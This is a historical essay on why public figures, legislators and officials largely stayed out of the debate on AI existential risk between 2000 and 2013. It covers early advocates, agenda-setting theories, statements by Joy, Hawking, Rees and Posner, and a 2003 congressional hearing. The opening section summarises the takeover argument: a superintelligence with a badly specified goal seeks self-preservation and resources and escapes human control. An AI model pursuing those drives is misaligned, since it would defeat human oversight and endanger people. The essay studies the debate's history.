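# Why public figures and governments largely stayed out of the debate on AI existential risk, 2000 to 2013

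## The debate before 2014 and how problems reach leaders

Between about 2000 and 2013, a small group of writers and researchers argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. They wrote papers and blog posts, held conferences and set up a few small institutes. Very few leaders joined them. "Leaders" here means famous public figures, wealthy donors, company executives, legislators and senior officials. Some leaders did speak or act in those years, and many more did after 2012.

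The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in 2002. It covers human extinction and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. This is perhaps still the canonical definition, according to the history of the field in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). "AI risk" here means the existential risk from AI systems that people cannot control. Leaders' remarks on job losses, biased software or military drones do not count as remarks on AI risk.

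### The argument and its advocates

The argument begins with the claim that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any goal, including one that its makers had specified badly. Whatever the goal, staying in operation, acquiring resources and becoming more capable would be useful intermediate aims. A machine as good as its makers at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version could do the same again, until it far exceeded people in nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers on the subject call such a machine a superintelligence. People could no more negotiate with it than chimpanzees can negotiate with people, according to Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), a short summary for general readers. The machine would need no malice to harm people, since "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". In 2002,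 Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

Every step of the argument was conditional. Nobody in the 2000s had a machine of the relevant kind or knew how to build one, and the case rested on reasoning rather than incidents or measurements. Advocates knew the obvious objection, that the danger was too far off to work on. Muehlhauser and Bostrom answered that economic incentives favor speed over safety, and they quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on how scientists pursue whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about the consequences later. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't establish when the danger would arrive, so a busy official could have accepted all of it and still put the matter off.

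The oldest of the organizations making the argument was founded to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27, 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. (The "singularity" is a predicted period of technological change too fast to foresee, usually attributed to AI that improves itself.) By the institute's own later account, Yudkowsky concluded between 2000 and 2003 that giving smarter-than-human AI human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the institute spent several years mainly writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it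 took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and moved to technical research.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, at first for three years, with money from the technology author James Martin. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls it surprising that the institute started, because academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and the institute's research had none of these. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and AI became a main research topic only around 2010. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, and its first technical AI safety researchers arrived in 2011 and 2012. So for roughly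 half the period, the most respectable of the advocates' institutions worked mostly on other subjects.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded in 2012, so it played no part in the debate for most of this period. In an article that appeared online in December 2013, Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed only their own two institutes as working most directly on AI risk.

The advocates' background also shaped what they asked for. The history of the field in Beard and Hobson's anthology traces its beginnings to transhumanists, people who hope that technology will carry humanity past its biological limits. They wanted AI, but feared uncontrolled AI partly because it threatened a future they very much wanted. Their request was to solve a hard problem in philosophy and computer science before building it, which is awkward to ask of a government. A legislator would have found it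 easier to recognize what the computer scientist Bill Joy called for in *Wired* magazine in 2000, which was limits on the most dangerous technologies.

### How problems gain attention

Most problems never reach leaders, and being right about a problem does not guarantee that it will. Obscurity by itself is therefore weak evidence that anyone behaved oddly. Political scientists and sociologists have studied how some problems get leaders' attention. The political scientist John Kingdon defined the agenda as the list of subjects to which officials, and people close to them, are "paying some serious attention at any given time" (quoted in Smith, Shiffman and colleagues, *The rise and fall of global health issues*, 2021).

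The economist Anthony Downs thought that public attention to American domestic problems runs in a cycle of five stages. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post on his essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), reprints his description of them. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed. Then dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, suddenly alarm the public, and people are very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a fix would cost and whose comforts it would disturb, and then their interest declines. In the long final stage, attention returns only in bursts, although the agencies and programs that governments created during the excitement usually survive.

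AI risk in the 2000s resembled Downs's pre-problem stage in that a few specialists were alarmed and the public was indifferent. But Downs assumed that the harm already existed, and was usually at its worst before the public noticed, whereas AI risk had no victims. His theory suggests that public attention to AI risk would have to wait for a dramatic event, but a sufficiently dramatic one might be the catastrophe itself. He also wrote that alarm could arise "for other reasons", but did not specify them. His theory explains how attention fades much better than it explains why some problems never receive any.

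Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the US federal government. They coded 2,071 events between 1933 and mid-1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The environment had no events before the 1960s, and two thirds of its total came in the 1970s and early 1980s. In areas such as defense and welfare, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. These counts are a rough measure of attention, since a government can reshuffle its offices without changing policy. Still, the higher activity after the peak fits one explanation they offer, that a new issue has to clear an "initial hurdle of legitimacy". Once a program exists, nobody asks whether the subject is the government's business, and the program has employees and clients who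 will defend it. AI risk had no program, employees or clients, so it still had to clear that hurdle.

An alarming discovery doesn't reliably start the cycle either. The identification of Rice's whale, the most endangered of the great whales, set off no such wave of coverage, according to *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species*. Unlike the scientists who identified the whale, people warning about AI risk had no physical example to show.

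Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), paid more attention to what happens inside government. He described three largely independent streams: problems that officials recognize, policy proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections, the public mood, and pressure from organized groups. Change becomes likely when the streams meet in what he called a policy window. Joining them usually takes a policy entrepreneur, someone willing to put time and reputation into a proposal. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells one of his opening examples. In the early 1970s, the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programs, was a persistent worry in Washington, and none of the available solutions seemed to fit. The head of a policy group had come across the idea of competing private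 health plans. The idea came at the right moment and led to health maintenance organizations.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) is a modern example of a proposal in a favorable position. It applies Kingdon's scheme to a plan for age ratings on songs. According to the paper, research documents children's exposure to explicit content, software can do the rating, and recent child-safety laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act provide political momentum. A minister could learn from the proposal what to do next, whether or not the window opens.

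AI risk had little in any of Kingdon's three streams. Officials recognize problems through statistics, complaints about existing programs, and focusing events, which are sudden and visible. AI risk produced none of these. On the policy side, Muehlhauser and Bostrom could list only research questions and outreach, even at the end of 2013. One of their questions was how to encourage governments to shift funding from risk-increasing technologies to risk-decreasing ones, which is not yet a policy proposal. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complained that writers on the subject had treated it as a technical challenge when it was also a political one. He had his own reasons for saying so, since he wanted a quite different economic system, but the description is accurate for most of this literature. In the politics stream, there was no organized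 constituency, such as concerned voters, an industry that stood to gain, a patients' group or a union. Kingdon's scheme therefore predicts, more firmly than Downs's does, that even a frightening event would have led to little legislation if nobody had a bill ready.

In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that problems compete for limited attention in public arenas such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations, research communities and films. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can handle at once. Newspapers have limited space, legislative committees have limited hearing days, and people have limited compassion. Shaimaa and Bialous (2023), in *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States*, describe the model in detail, including the features that help a problem win attention: drama, novelty, good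 timing, and a fit with the culture's existing worries and the interests of the powerful. Networks of what Hilgartner and Bosk called operatives, such as officials, activists and professionals, promote their own problems. Success in one arena makes success in others more likely. A few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number hold some attention because groups of professionals and activists keep promoting them, and most stay on the margins.

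Hilgartner and Bosk's most relevant claim for AI risk is that how well a problem competes for attention has no strong connection with how much harm it does or how many people it affects. People who warned about AI risk relied heavily on the size of the stakes. If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, that gave them almost no advantage. In the 2000s, AI risk also had to compete with the attacks of September 2001, two wars and a financial crisis. It was more dramatic than most problems, but films had been using that drama for decades and little of the novelty was left. It also had very few operatives. One would expect it to stay on the margins until somebody with a place in one of the larger arenas took it up.

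The "limited room" for public problems can grow. Smith and colleagues compared attention to several diseases in 2019 and 2020, when COVID-19 took over the news. Their measures for HIV/AIDS, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease fell by as much as 21 percent in some cases and rose by as much as 41 percent in others, and in some arenas total attention grew. Leaders' preoccupation with terrorism and the banks therefore cannot fully explain why they stayed out of the AI debate. The shortage of people pushing the issue probably explains more. Other new technologies have also received little attention. Nisbet (2006) examined twenty-five years of coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and asked why plant biotechnology, which had products on sale, had stirred so little controversy in the United States compared with the rest of the world.

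These theories differ on what would have had to change. Downs's theory points to a shock, Kingdon's to a usable proposal and a favorable political moment, and Hilgartner and Bosk's to new and better-placed advocates. All of them were built around publics, media and governments, and they do not account well for billionaires or famous scientists, who have no need to wait for a policy window or ration hearing days. Such people can take up an unpopular subject whenever they find it convincing. Explaining why so few did requires looking at them as individuals and at whom they trusted.

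### From advocate to government

Trust mattered more for AI existential risk than for most problems because outsiders could not check the claim themselves. A senator can see smog, but most senators would want to ask an expert whether a machine could redesign itself to exceed human ability. Such a warning normally has to pass from the advocate to an expert gatekeeper, a person or body others rely on to judge whether a claim deserves attention. From there it goes to a public figure or donor, and then to government.

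A problem may fail to reach leaders because its advocate never approaches anyone with influence, or because the advocate publishes where experts do not look. Much of the early discussion took place on mailing lists and blogs. By contrast, Sandberg recalls that the Oxford researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize as academic, sometimes on less relevant topics, to pay the bills.

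A problem can fail to reach leaders because an expert says nothing about it. The expert may have read the argument and found it wrong, may never have read it, or may half agree and see no reason to say so in public. A senator cannot tell which of these reasons explains the silence.

A public figure or donor who hears the warning may ask an expert, find the expert unconcerned and drop the matter. Others may believe the warning but fear looking foolish. Sociologists use threshold models to describe situations in which each person will speak only once enough others have. In such a situation, a fair number of people can believe the warning while almost none say so publicly. A donor may also accept the danger but doubt that the people asking for money can do anything about it.

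When a problem reaches government, officials ask which agency would handle it, what that agency would do first, and who would give the minister credit for acting. An official who cannot answer these questions may do nothing, even if fully persuaded that the problem is serious.

The order is not fixed. Joy was both an expert and a public figure, so he could skip a step. Martin paid for the Oxford institute without waiting for computer scientists to agree that AI was dangerous. But the institute spent its first years largely on human enhancement, so his funding helped work on AI risk only modestly before about 2010.

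## What public figures said between 2000 and 2013

Several famous people talked about dangerous AI in these years, mostly between 2000 and 2005. They usually mentioned it alongside other dangers or as part of a hopeful story about technology, and few called for action.

### Joy's call for limits

In April 2000, *Wired* printed *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil after a conference. Kurzweil argued that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he took it seriously this time because he respected Kurzweil.

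The essay covers robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Joy worried that a robot, a germ or a microscopic machine might copy itself, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also feared that small groups could use these technologies to cause mass destruction, because the groups would need knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities.

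Joy's reasoning about AI was mostly based on hardware. Until 1999 he had thought that chips might stop improving around 2010. News about molecular electronics changed his mind, and he now expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030. He thought this would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that from there it was "only a small step" to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. The weak point in this argument is the jump from computing power to intelligence. Joy half conceded this when he wrote that in his own work he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He also did not use the argument about badly specified goals that the Singularity Institute later made. In his scenarios, robots outcompete people for resources, or people come to depend on machines so heavily that they can no longer turn the machines off.

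His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. To check compliance, he wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, along with an ethical oath for scientists and engineers and a duty to report violations. He expected strong resistance because inspectors would need access to private companies and their trade secrets. An official who read this would have understood the request and seen that it meant policing some of the country's most profitable industries.

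Joy said he had raised the issues at two events of the Aspen Institute, a policy forum, and had suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up in its work with the Pugwash conferences on arms control. No government adopted relinquishment for AI research.

Joy's essay got noticed. Within days, the *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, asked a science fiction writer for a reply, as Sawyer recalled in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015). Joy was still giving his warning in public in October 2000, and Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, presented it to readers of a local New Jersey paper as a choice between *Star Trek* and *Terminator*. The same month, Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

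Robotics was the first of the three technologies in Joy's subtitle, but the introduction to Kurzweil's reply describes Joy's target as self-replicating technologies "such as nanobots". In *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, O'Keefe (2007) left out AI altogether, telling readers of *Fortune* that Joy's cover story had been about "nanotechnology run amok". Joy's article was probably the best-known warning of the period, but at least some readers had come to see it as a warning about nanotechnology rather than AI.

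### Hawking's remark about computers

In 2001 the German magazine *Focus* asked the physicist Stephen Hawking which was more likely to follow mankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super race. Angelica later obtained his original wording (*Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, 2001). Hawking wrote that genetic engineering would improve people, but slowly, because the effects of each change take about 18 years to appear, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He therefore saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over", and said people urgently needed direct connections between brains and computers, so that the machines would add to human intelligence.

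Hawking, perhaps the most famous scientist alive at the time, was warning about AI specifically. But his warning was only a few sentences long, and its only argument was how fast computing was progressing. His remedy was to develop another technology faster, which gave governments nothing to restrain.

Newspapers treated Hawking's warning as a story about genetics. In *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, Paton Walsh (2001) told *Observer* readers that Hawking had "reignited the debate over genetic engineering", and the only critic he quoted came from GeneWatch, a genetics policy group. He mentioned the brain connections further down. The *Independent* also led with the idea of engineering humans. In the *New Zealand Herald*, Jeremy Rees wrote of a "Terminator-style future". The coverage was partly understandable, because the reporters were working from a German translation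 and Hawking had begun his answer with genetic engineering.

The brief debate that followed was about the remedy. According to Angelica (2001), in *Hawking on AI dominance*, Kurzweil answered Hawking on CNN on September 4, objecting that genetic engineering would be far too slow. After seeing Hawking's original wording, Kurzweil said it was closer to his own thinking. Angelica sent out the correction on September 14, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when it was unlikely to get much attention.

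Hawking meant what he had written, and he repeated it in almost the same sentences in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001), an interview published in the *Daily Telegraph* on October 17. He had also used his fame in politics, backing the Labour Party in that year's British election and recording a video endorsing Al Gore for US president. When Highfield asked about George W. Bush, Hawking complained about missile defense, Alaskan oil and the Kyoto climate treaty. He was willing to enter politics, and he seems to have believed that AI was dangerous, but he did not treat AI as a political issue. Years later he gave the *Financial Times* nearly the same sentences. By then several Silicon Valley tycoons were also issuing warnings, according to Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*.

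### Two books on catastrophe

Martin Rees, who held the prestigious honorary post of Astronomer Royal in Britain, listed AI among several dangers in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. In a talk printed by the New Statesman (2014), Rees recalled that he had put a question mark after the title, but his publisher removed it, and the American publisher changed "Century" to "Hour". The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* names genetically modified organisms, self-reproducing nanomachines and super-intelligent robots as threats in the book. *End of the world?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar list and remarks that such threats are hard to treat because "they don't yet exist and may never do so".

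In the book's most quoted line, Rees put the odds that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive the century at no better than 50-50. Tickell quoted the line in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* and replied that he had more faith in human ingenuity. Bostrom (2009) restated the figure as the odds that "we" would survive the century, which is a stronger claim, since a civilization can collapse without the species dying out. Either way, the figure covers every danger Rees could think of, from germs to terrorism, so readers can't tell from it how worried he was about AI.

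In the New Statesman talk, Rees said that on such subjects he was far outside his expertise and spoke as a "citizen scientist". He explained in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that the book had grown out of years of talks on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists, which may be why AI appears as one item on a long list. After the book came out, he served as president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, so for several years one of the country's best-placed scientists was on record as thinking that superintelligent machines might be a threat. He eventually helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

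Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge and one of the most cited legal scholars of his time, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. Readers disagree about how much it covered AI. MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* says he discussed the subject "at some length" and quotes several passages. In them, Posner wrote that robots with more than human intelligence might arrive within decades, and that people might then be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". He added that robots, whether or not they were conscious, might turn on their makers unless programmed carefully. But Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on an investor's blog, was disappointed that Posner "gave little attention to the risks of AI".

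*The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reports that Posner described the danger of superintelligent machines vividly, with an affectionate retelling of the film *The Matrix*, but then set it aside because such machines would take decades of scientific progress. He chose four other risks for proper analysis: asteroid impacts, bioterrorism, abrupt climate change and an accident in a particle accelerator.

Posner wanted to weigh catastrophes by costs and benefits, which was easier to do for the accelerator accident than for AI. In the feared scenario, a collision produces a speck of "strange matter" that converts everything it touches, until the Earth is a ball about 100 meters across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely, but two laboratories had calculated upper limits on the probability, one of them 1 in 500 million a year and the other 1 in 500,000, according to Parson. Posner therefore had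 a range of numbers, a particular machine that had started up in 2000, and a decision somebody could make about it. He had none of these for AI. He gave distance in time as his reason for dropping AI risk, but he would have had little basis for a cost-benefit analysis anyway.

MIRI also found no sign that Posner knew the work of Joy, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. He seemed to know the subject only from Kurzweil's 1999 book, and he feared that robots would become self-aware and refuse to take orders, which was not the advocates' argument. The missing citations are weak evidence that he didn't know their work, particularly since Parson thought he had written the book in extreme haste. But they do suggest that a very well-read judge could write about the end of the world four years after the *Wired* essay without coming across the advocates.

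Posner's main institutional proposal was a center to assess and respond to catastrophic risks of all kinds. Peter, the reviewer on the investor's blog, thought AI deserved more attention but doubted that law had much to offer on it. He guessed that Posner had passed over AI because it was an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve. The neglect was already visible at the time. According to the book's description, as reproduced by the bookseller Labyrinth Books, the possible disasters included conquest by superintelligent robots and concerned reputable scientists "but not... the general public or the nation's policymakers".

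### Kurzweil, Gates and the Singularity Summits

People in business or politics who heard about superhuman AI in the 2000s probably heard about it from an optimist. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that people would merge with their machines and that technology would overcome aging, illness, hunger and poverty. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. In 2006 Kurzweil gave 40 paid speeches at $25,000 each, according to O'Keefe, and he was telling audiences that computers would be more intelligent than people by 2027.

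Kurzweil acknowledged the dangers in his book, but his conclusions about them gave governments little to do. The jacket text calls the threats considerable and the book "radically optimistic" in the same sentence, and the book has sections on existential risks and on protection from "unfriendly" AI. Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, quotes Kurzweil's view that no purely technical safeguard could work, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around it. Pueyo points out that Kurzweil also held that an open free-market system gave the best chance of an AI that served human interests. A reader who believed both claims could reasonably have finished the book without wanting a new law.

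Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, endorsed Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He called Kurzweil "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence" and praised the vision of humanity transcending its biological limits. Gates gave no warning, whereas Bill Joy, in an endorsement printed alongside his, wrote that he differed from Kurzweil "on the balance of promise and peril". Gates therefore welcomed the prospect, at least in public, and there is no known record of his endorsement leading to work on safety.

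Gates very likely knew of the argument, though endorsers don't always read every chapter. He had also praised Kurzweil's earlier book, according to Penguin Random House's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which Joy had found a long passage on people losing control to machines. Gates twice had Kurzweil to dinner to ask him about the future of technology, as O'Keefe reported. A later remark may explain his calm. He said that human-like AI would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says", and that climate change and other problems would come first, according to Emerj. Whether he already thought so in 2005 is unknown.

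From 2006 the Singularity Summit put advocates of AI safety on the same stage as well-known scientists and executives. The Singularity Institute founded it with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first summit, at Stanford, filled more than 1,800 seats and had a waiting list of another 1,000 people, according to an account in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people came to the 2009 meeting in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Speakers over the years included Intel's chief technology officer, Google's Peter Norvig, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman.

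Well-known speakers at the summits did not necessarily warn about AI, and someone who came to hear them could have heard little about the danger. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists nearly 150 talks and panels from 2006 to 2012. Only one title, Bostrom's in 2006, mentions both artificial intelligence and existential risk. Three more mention "friendly" AI, the institute's term for AI that is safe for people. Titles miss some relevant talks, such as Stephen Omohundro's in 2007 on "the nature of self-improving artificial intelligence", which bore directly on the advocates' argument. But most of the other titles concern brains, longevity, computing, economics or the singularity in general. Pinker spoke on the history of violence, and the Intel executive spoke on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

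The Summits' list of speakers includes no serving legislator or minister. Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate intelligent machines, complained before the first meeting that none of the announced speakers seemed likely to argue for regulation. The environmental writer Bill McKibben came closest, but by Hibbard's account he wanted to ban the radical new technologies, and Hibbard thought no one could persuade every government to do that. The Summits brought the subject to engineers and investors, with no particular request to government.

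### Counting statements and interpreting silence

Bostrom found "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk in recent years: a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie, the books by Rees and Posner, and his own 2002 paper. "Serious" was his own judgment, and his count leaves out Joy's essay and Kurzweil's bestseller, which probably reached far more people. The four works he counted deal with existential risk in general, so the number for AI alone would be lower.

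A member of MIRI's circle and two interns later collected opinions on whether the world's elites would handle advanced AI well. *Elites and AI*, the resulting collection, mostly quotes people from the small world of AI safety and its blogs. The only technology executive it quotes is Joy, from his 2000 essay. The shortage of prominent names is notable because the compilers had every reason to look for such allies. But they warned that they had only gathered quotations they happened to find, and their question was narrower than whether AI was dangerous.

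Counting news stories would bring other problems. Hawking's single answer to *Focus* produced articles in at least three countries, most of them about genetic engineering. A search for "artificial intelligence" would make this one remark look like a burst of concern, and a search for "existential risk" would probably miss it. Joy's essay would turn up under nanotechnology. A count of articles also cannot show whether a leader who said nothing had heard the argument.

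Ignorance must explain some of public figures' silence. Posner was an unusually curious reader and still seems to have missed the advocates' work, so a typical senator could easily have missed all of it. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for technology executives, because Kurzweil was widely read and spoke often.

Others heard the argument and rejected it, though for different reasons. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 in 2002 that no computer would show human-level consciousness by 2029. He called the singularity "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people", a belief driven by religious feeling, according to O'Keefe. Someone who doesn't expect such a machine sees no danger to discuss. Joy flew to Los Angeles to show the passages that had frightened him to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that the changes would come, but gradually,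 and that people would get used to them.

Gates and Posner both took the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, and Posner at least treated the danger as a matter for a later decade. Postponing a concern in this way is easy to mistake for dismissing it, but it leaves a person free to change position quickly if the technology seems to be arriving sooner.

People who worried but kept quiet are the hardest to document. Joy wrote that many people who knew about the dangers seemed "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they told him that none of this was new, that experts had written about it and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied it all day. He assumed they were hiding their fear. Their answers are equally consistent with not being afraid because they believed somebody else was dealing with the dangers. Joy also mentioned finding others as concerned as he was, but he didn't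 name them.

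## What legislatures and governments did before 2014

Few of the public figures who spoke about dangerous AI asked governments to do anything about it. Even so, the US Congress passed a law in 2003 that mentioned AI exceeding human capacity and ordered a study that had to cover AI. The study appeared in 2006, but its chapter on responsible development left AI out. Members of Congress had sat in a hearing where a colleague asked experts how soon technology would produce something more intelligent than people, so ignorance cannot explain all of this.

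### The hearing of April 2003

Congress came to the subject through nanotechnology. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $116 million in 1997 to $697 million in 2002, according to *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006), a study of the nanotechnology law that followed. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Mike Honda, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill to coordinate and fund nanotechnology research. On April 9, 2003, the committee met to discuss how the technology might affect society.

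The committee's briefing paper, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), gave two cultural reasons for the hearing: Joy's essay in *Wired* and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, in which swarms of microscopic robots threaten people. The paper summarized Joy's fear as one of "intelligent, self-replicating, nanoscale robots", which merged his separate worries about AI and nanotechnology. It added that many experts thought his predictions belonged in science fiction. Members who knew Joy's argument only from this paper would have thought of AI as a possible feature of tiny robots.

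There was also a scare about "gray goo", a scenario in which microscopic machines copy themselves without limit and take the resources that people need. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group, had published a critical report on nanotechnology in 2003. Fisher and Mahajan think the report may have influenced Prince Charles, then heir to the British throne, who called for a precautionary approach. His intervention set off a new round of public references to gray goo in April, the month of the hearing.

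Most of the members who spoke were more worried about public fear than about the robots. Boehlert said he did not share the fear of gray goo, but he worried that the debate "could turn into gray goo". Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, recalled how bad public perceptions had hurt nuclear power and genetically modified food. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, complained in his written statement of "scare-mongering tactics" by groups that wanted to stop the research. These members wanted studies of nanotechnology's effects on society partly so they could tell voters that someone had examined those effects.

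Of the four witnesses, only Kurzweil was known for work on AI. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, ran a center that studied how nanoparticles behave in the body and the environment. Langdon Winner was a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced nanotechnology. Nobody from the Singularity Institute appeared. The questions the committee sent the witnesses in advance did not mention AI.

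Boehlert asked each of the four to name the most serious legitimate concern about nanotechnology, and none named AI. Kurzweil chose self-replicating machines, though he thought engineered germs were the nearer danger. Colvin chose the health and environmental effects of particles already in use. Winner talked about irreversible harm. Peterson wanted more research on near-term effects and a review by unbiased physicists of whether molecular-scale factories were possible.

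Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, then spent almost all of his five minutes on superhuman intelligence. He said it might come from genetic engineering, machines or some combination, and he called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" because it had given people nuclear fusion. He said less than a decade had passed between Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need for a system to control them. He compared the situation to Neanderthals meeting Cro-Magnons and wondered whether the next intelligence would be a competitor. He finished by asking each witness how many years it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's. He joked that they should pick a number long enough to be safe, since the members would forget it within a decade.

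Three of the committee's four witnesses put superhuman intelligence between 2028 and 2048: Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin said 45, and Peterson said 25 to 30. Winner, the fourth, said, "I hope never." The committee therefore heard, from witnesses it had chosen, that this might happen within the lifetimes of many people in the room. The numbers are weak forecasts, because the witnesses made them up on the spot, only Kurzweil had a background in AI, and the question also covered people with enhanced brains.

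In that exchange, no witness told Sherman the advocates' reason for alarm, which was that a very capable machine might pursue a badly specified goal. Winner objected that researchers were working toward a "successor species" with public money and without asking the public, a complaint more about democracy than about safety. Kurzweil replied that the technology would enhance people instead of replacing them, and he pointed to patients who already had computers in their brains. Peterson was surprised that the question had come up.

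Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, worried that talk of a new species would scare people, and he asked Colvin whether nanotechnology researchers really aimed to create one. She sided with Kurzweil and called such prospects "very, very far out things" that nobody could study accurately. Near-term health effects were more mundane, she said, but they would decide whether the public accepted the technology. This was sensible advice from a chemist about nanotechnology, but it also gave the members an expert's reason to set Sherman's question aside.

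An exchange between Kurzweil and David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, suggests that timing mattered a lot. Wu said that if self-copying machines were close, Congress would want to give them a lot of attention and assign a team to look for the dangers. Kurzweil answered that they were several generations of technology away, although the generations were getting shorter. Wu was open in principle to restricting research. Later in the hearing he cited the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty as a ban on experiments that he thought had done good, and he said that drawing such lines was Congress's job. It seems he would have acted on a near danger, but Kurzweil had told him that this one was distant.

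Other members disliked the idea of oversight itself. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, objected to putting sociology majors in charge of engineers' goals, and he warned that advisory panels would give a forum to "the very nuts that you are trying to overcome". Sherman also mentioned that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was briefing many of his colleagues on the war in Iraq in another committee room during the hearing.

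### A clause about AI

The bill summary that the committee printed for the hearing included research on societal and ethical concerns but did not mention AI. The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which President George W. Bush signed on December 3, 2003, does mention it. The act requires the national nanotechnology program to ensure that "appropriate societal concerns" are considered while the technology develops. It names two in particular: using nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and using it "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Sherman is the most likely source of this wording, since he had asked about both possibilities in April, but the law does not identify who proposed it.

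The Act lists four ways to consider such concerns. Agencies had to set up a research program to identify them, and the nanotechnology research centers that the Act created had to include activities that addressed them. Researchers had to combine this work with technical research as far as possible. The program also had to hold public discussions, for example through citizens' panels. All four apply to societal concerns in general, and none requires work on AI.

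A separate section came closer to an order. It told the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the government as part of the National Academy of Sciences, to conduct a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for responsible development. Congress listed six topics:

1. machines at the nanoscale that copy themselves
2. the release of such machines into nature
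3. encryption
4. defensive technologies
5. the enhancement of human intelligence
6. the use of nanotechnology in developing AI

The sixth topic leaves out the words about exceeding human capacity, so a few pages on better computer chips might have satisfied it. Both provisions also cover AI only where nanotechnology helps to develop it, so the law would arguably not have covered a dangerous program written for ordinary computers.

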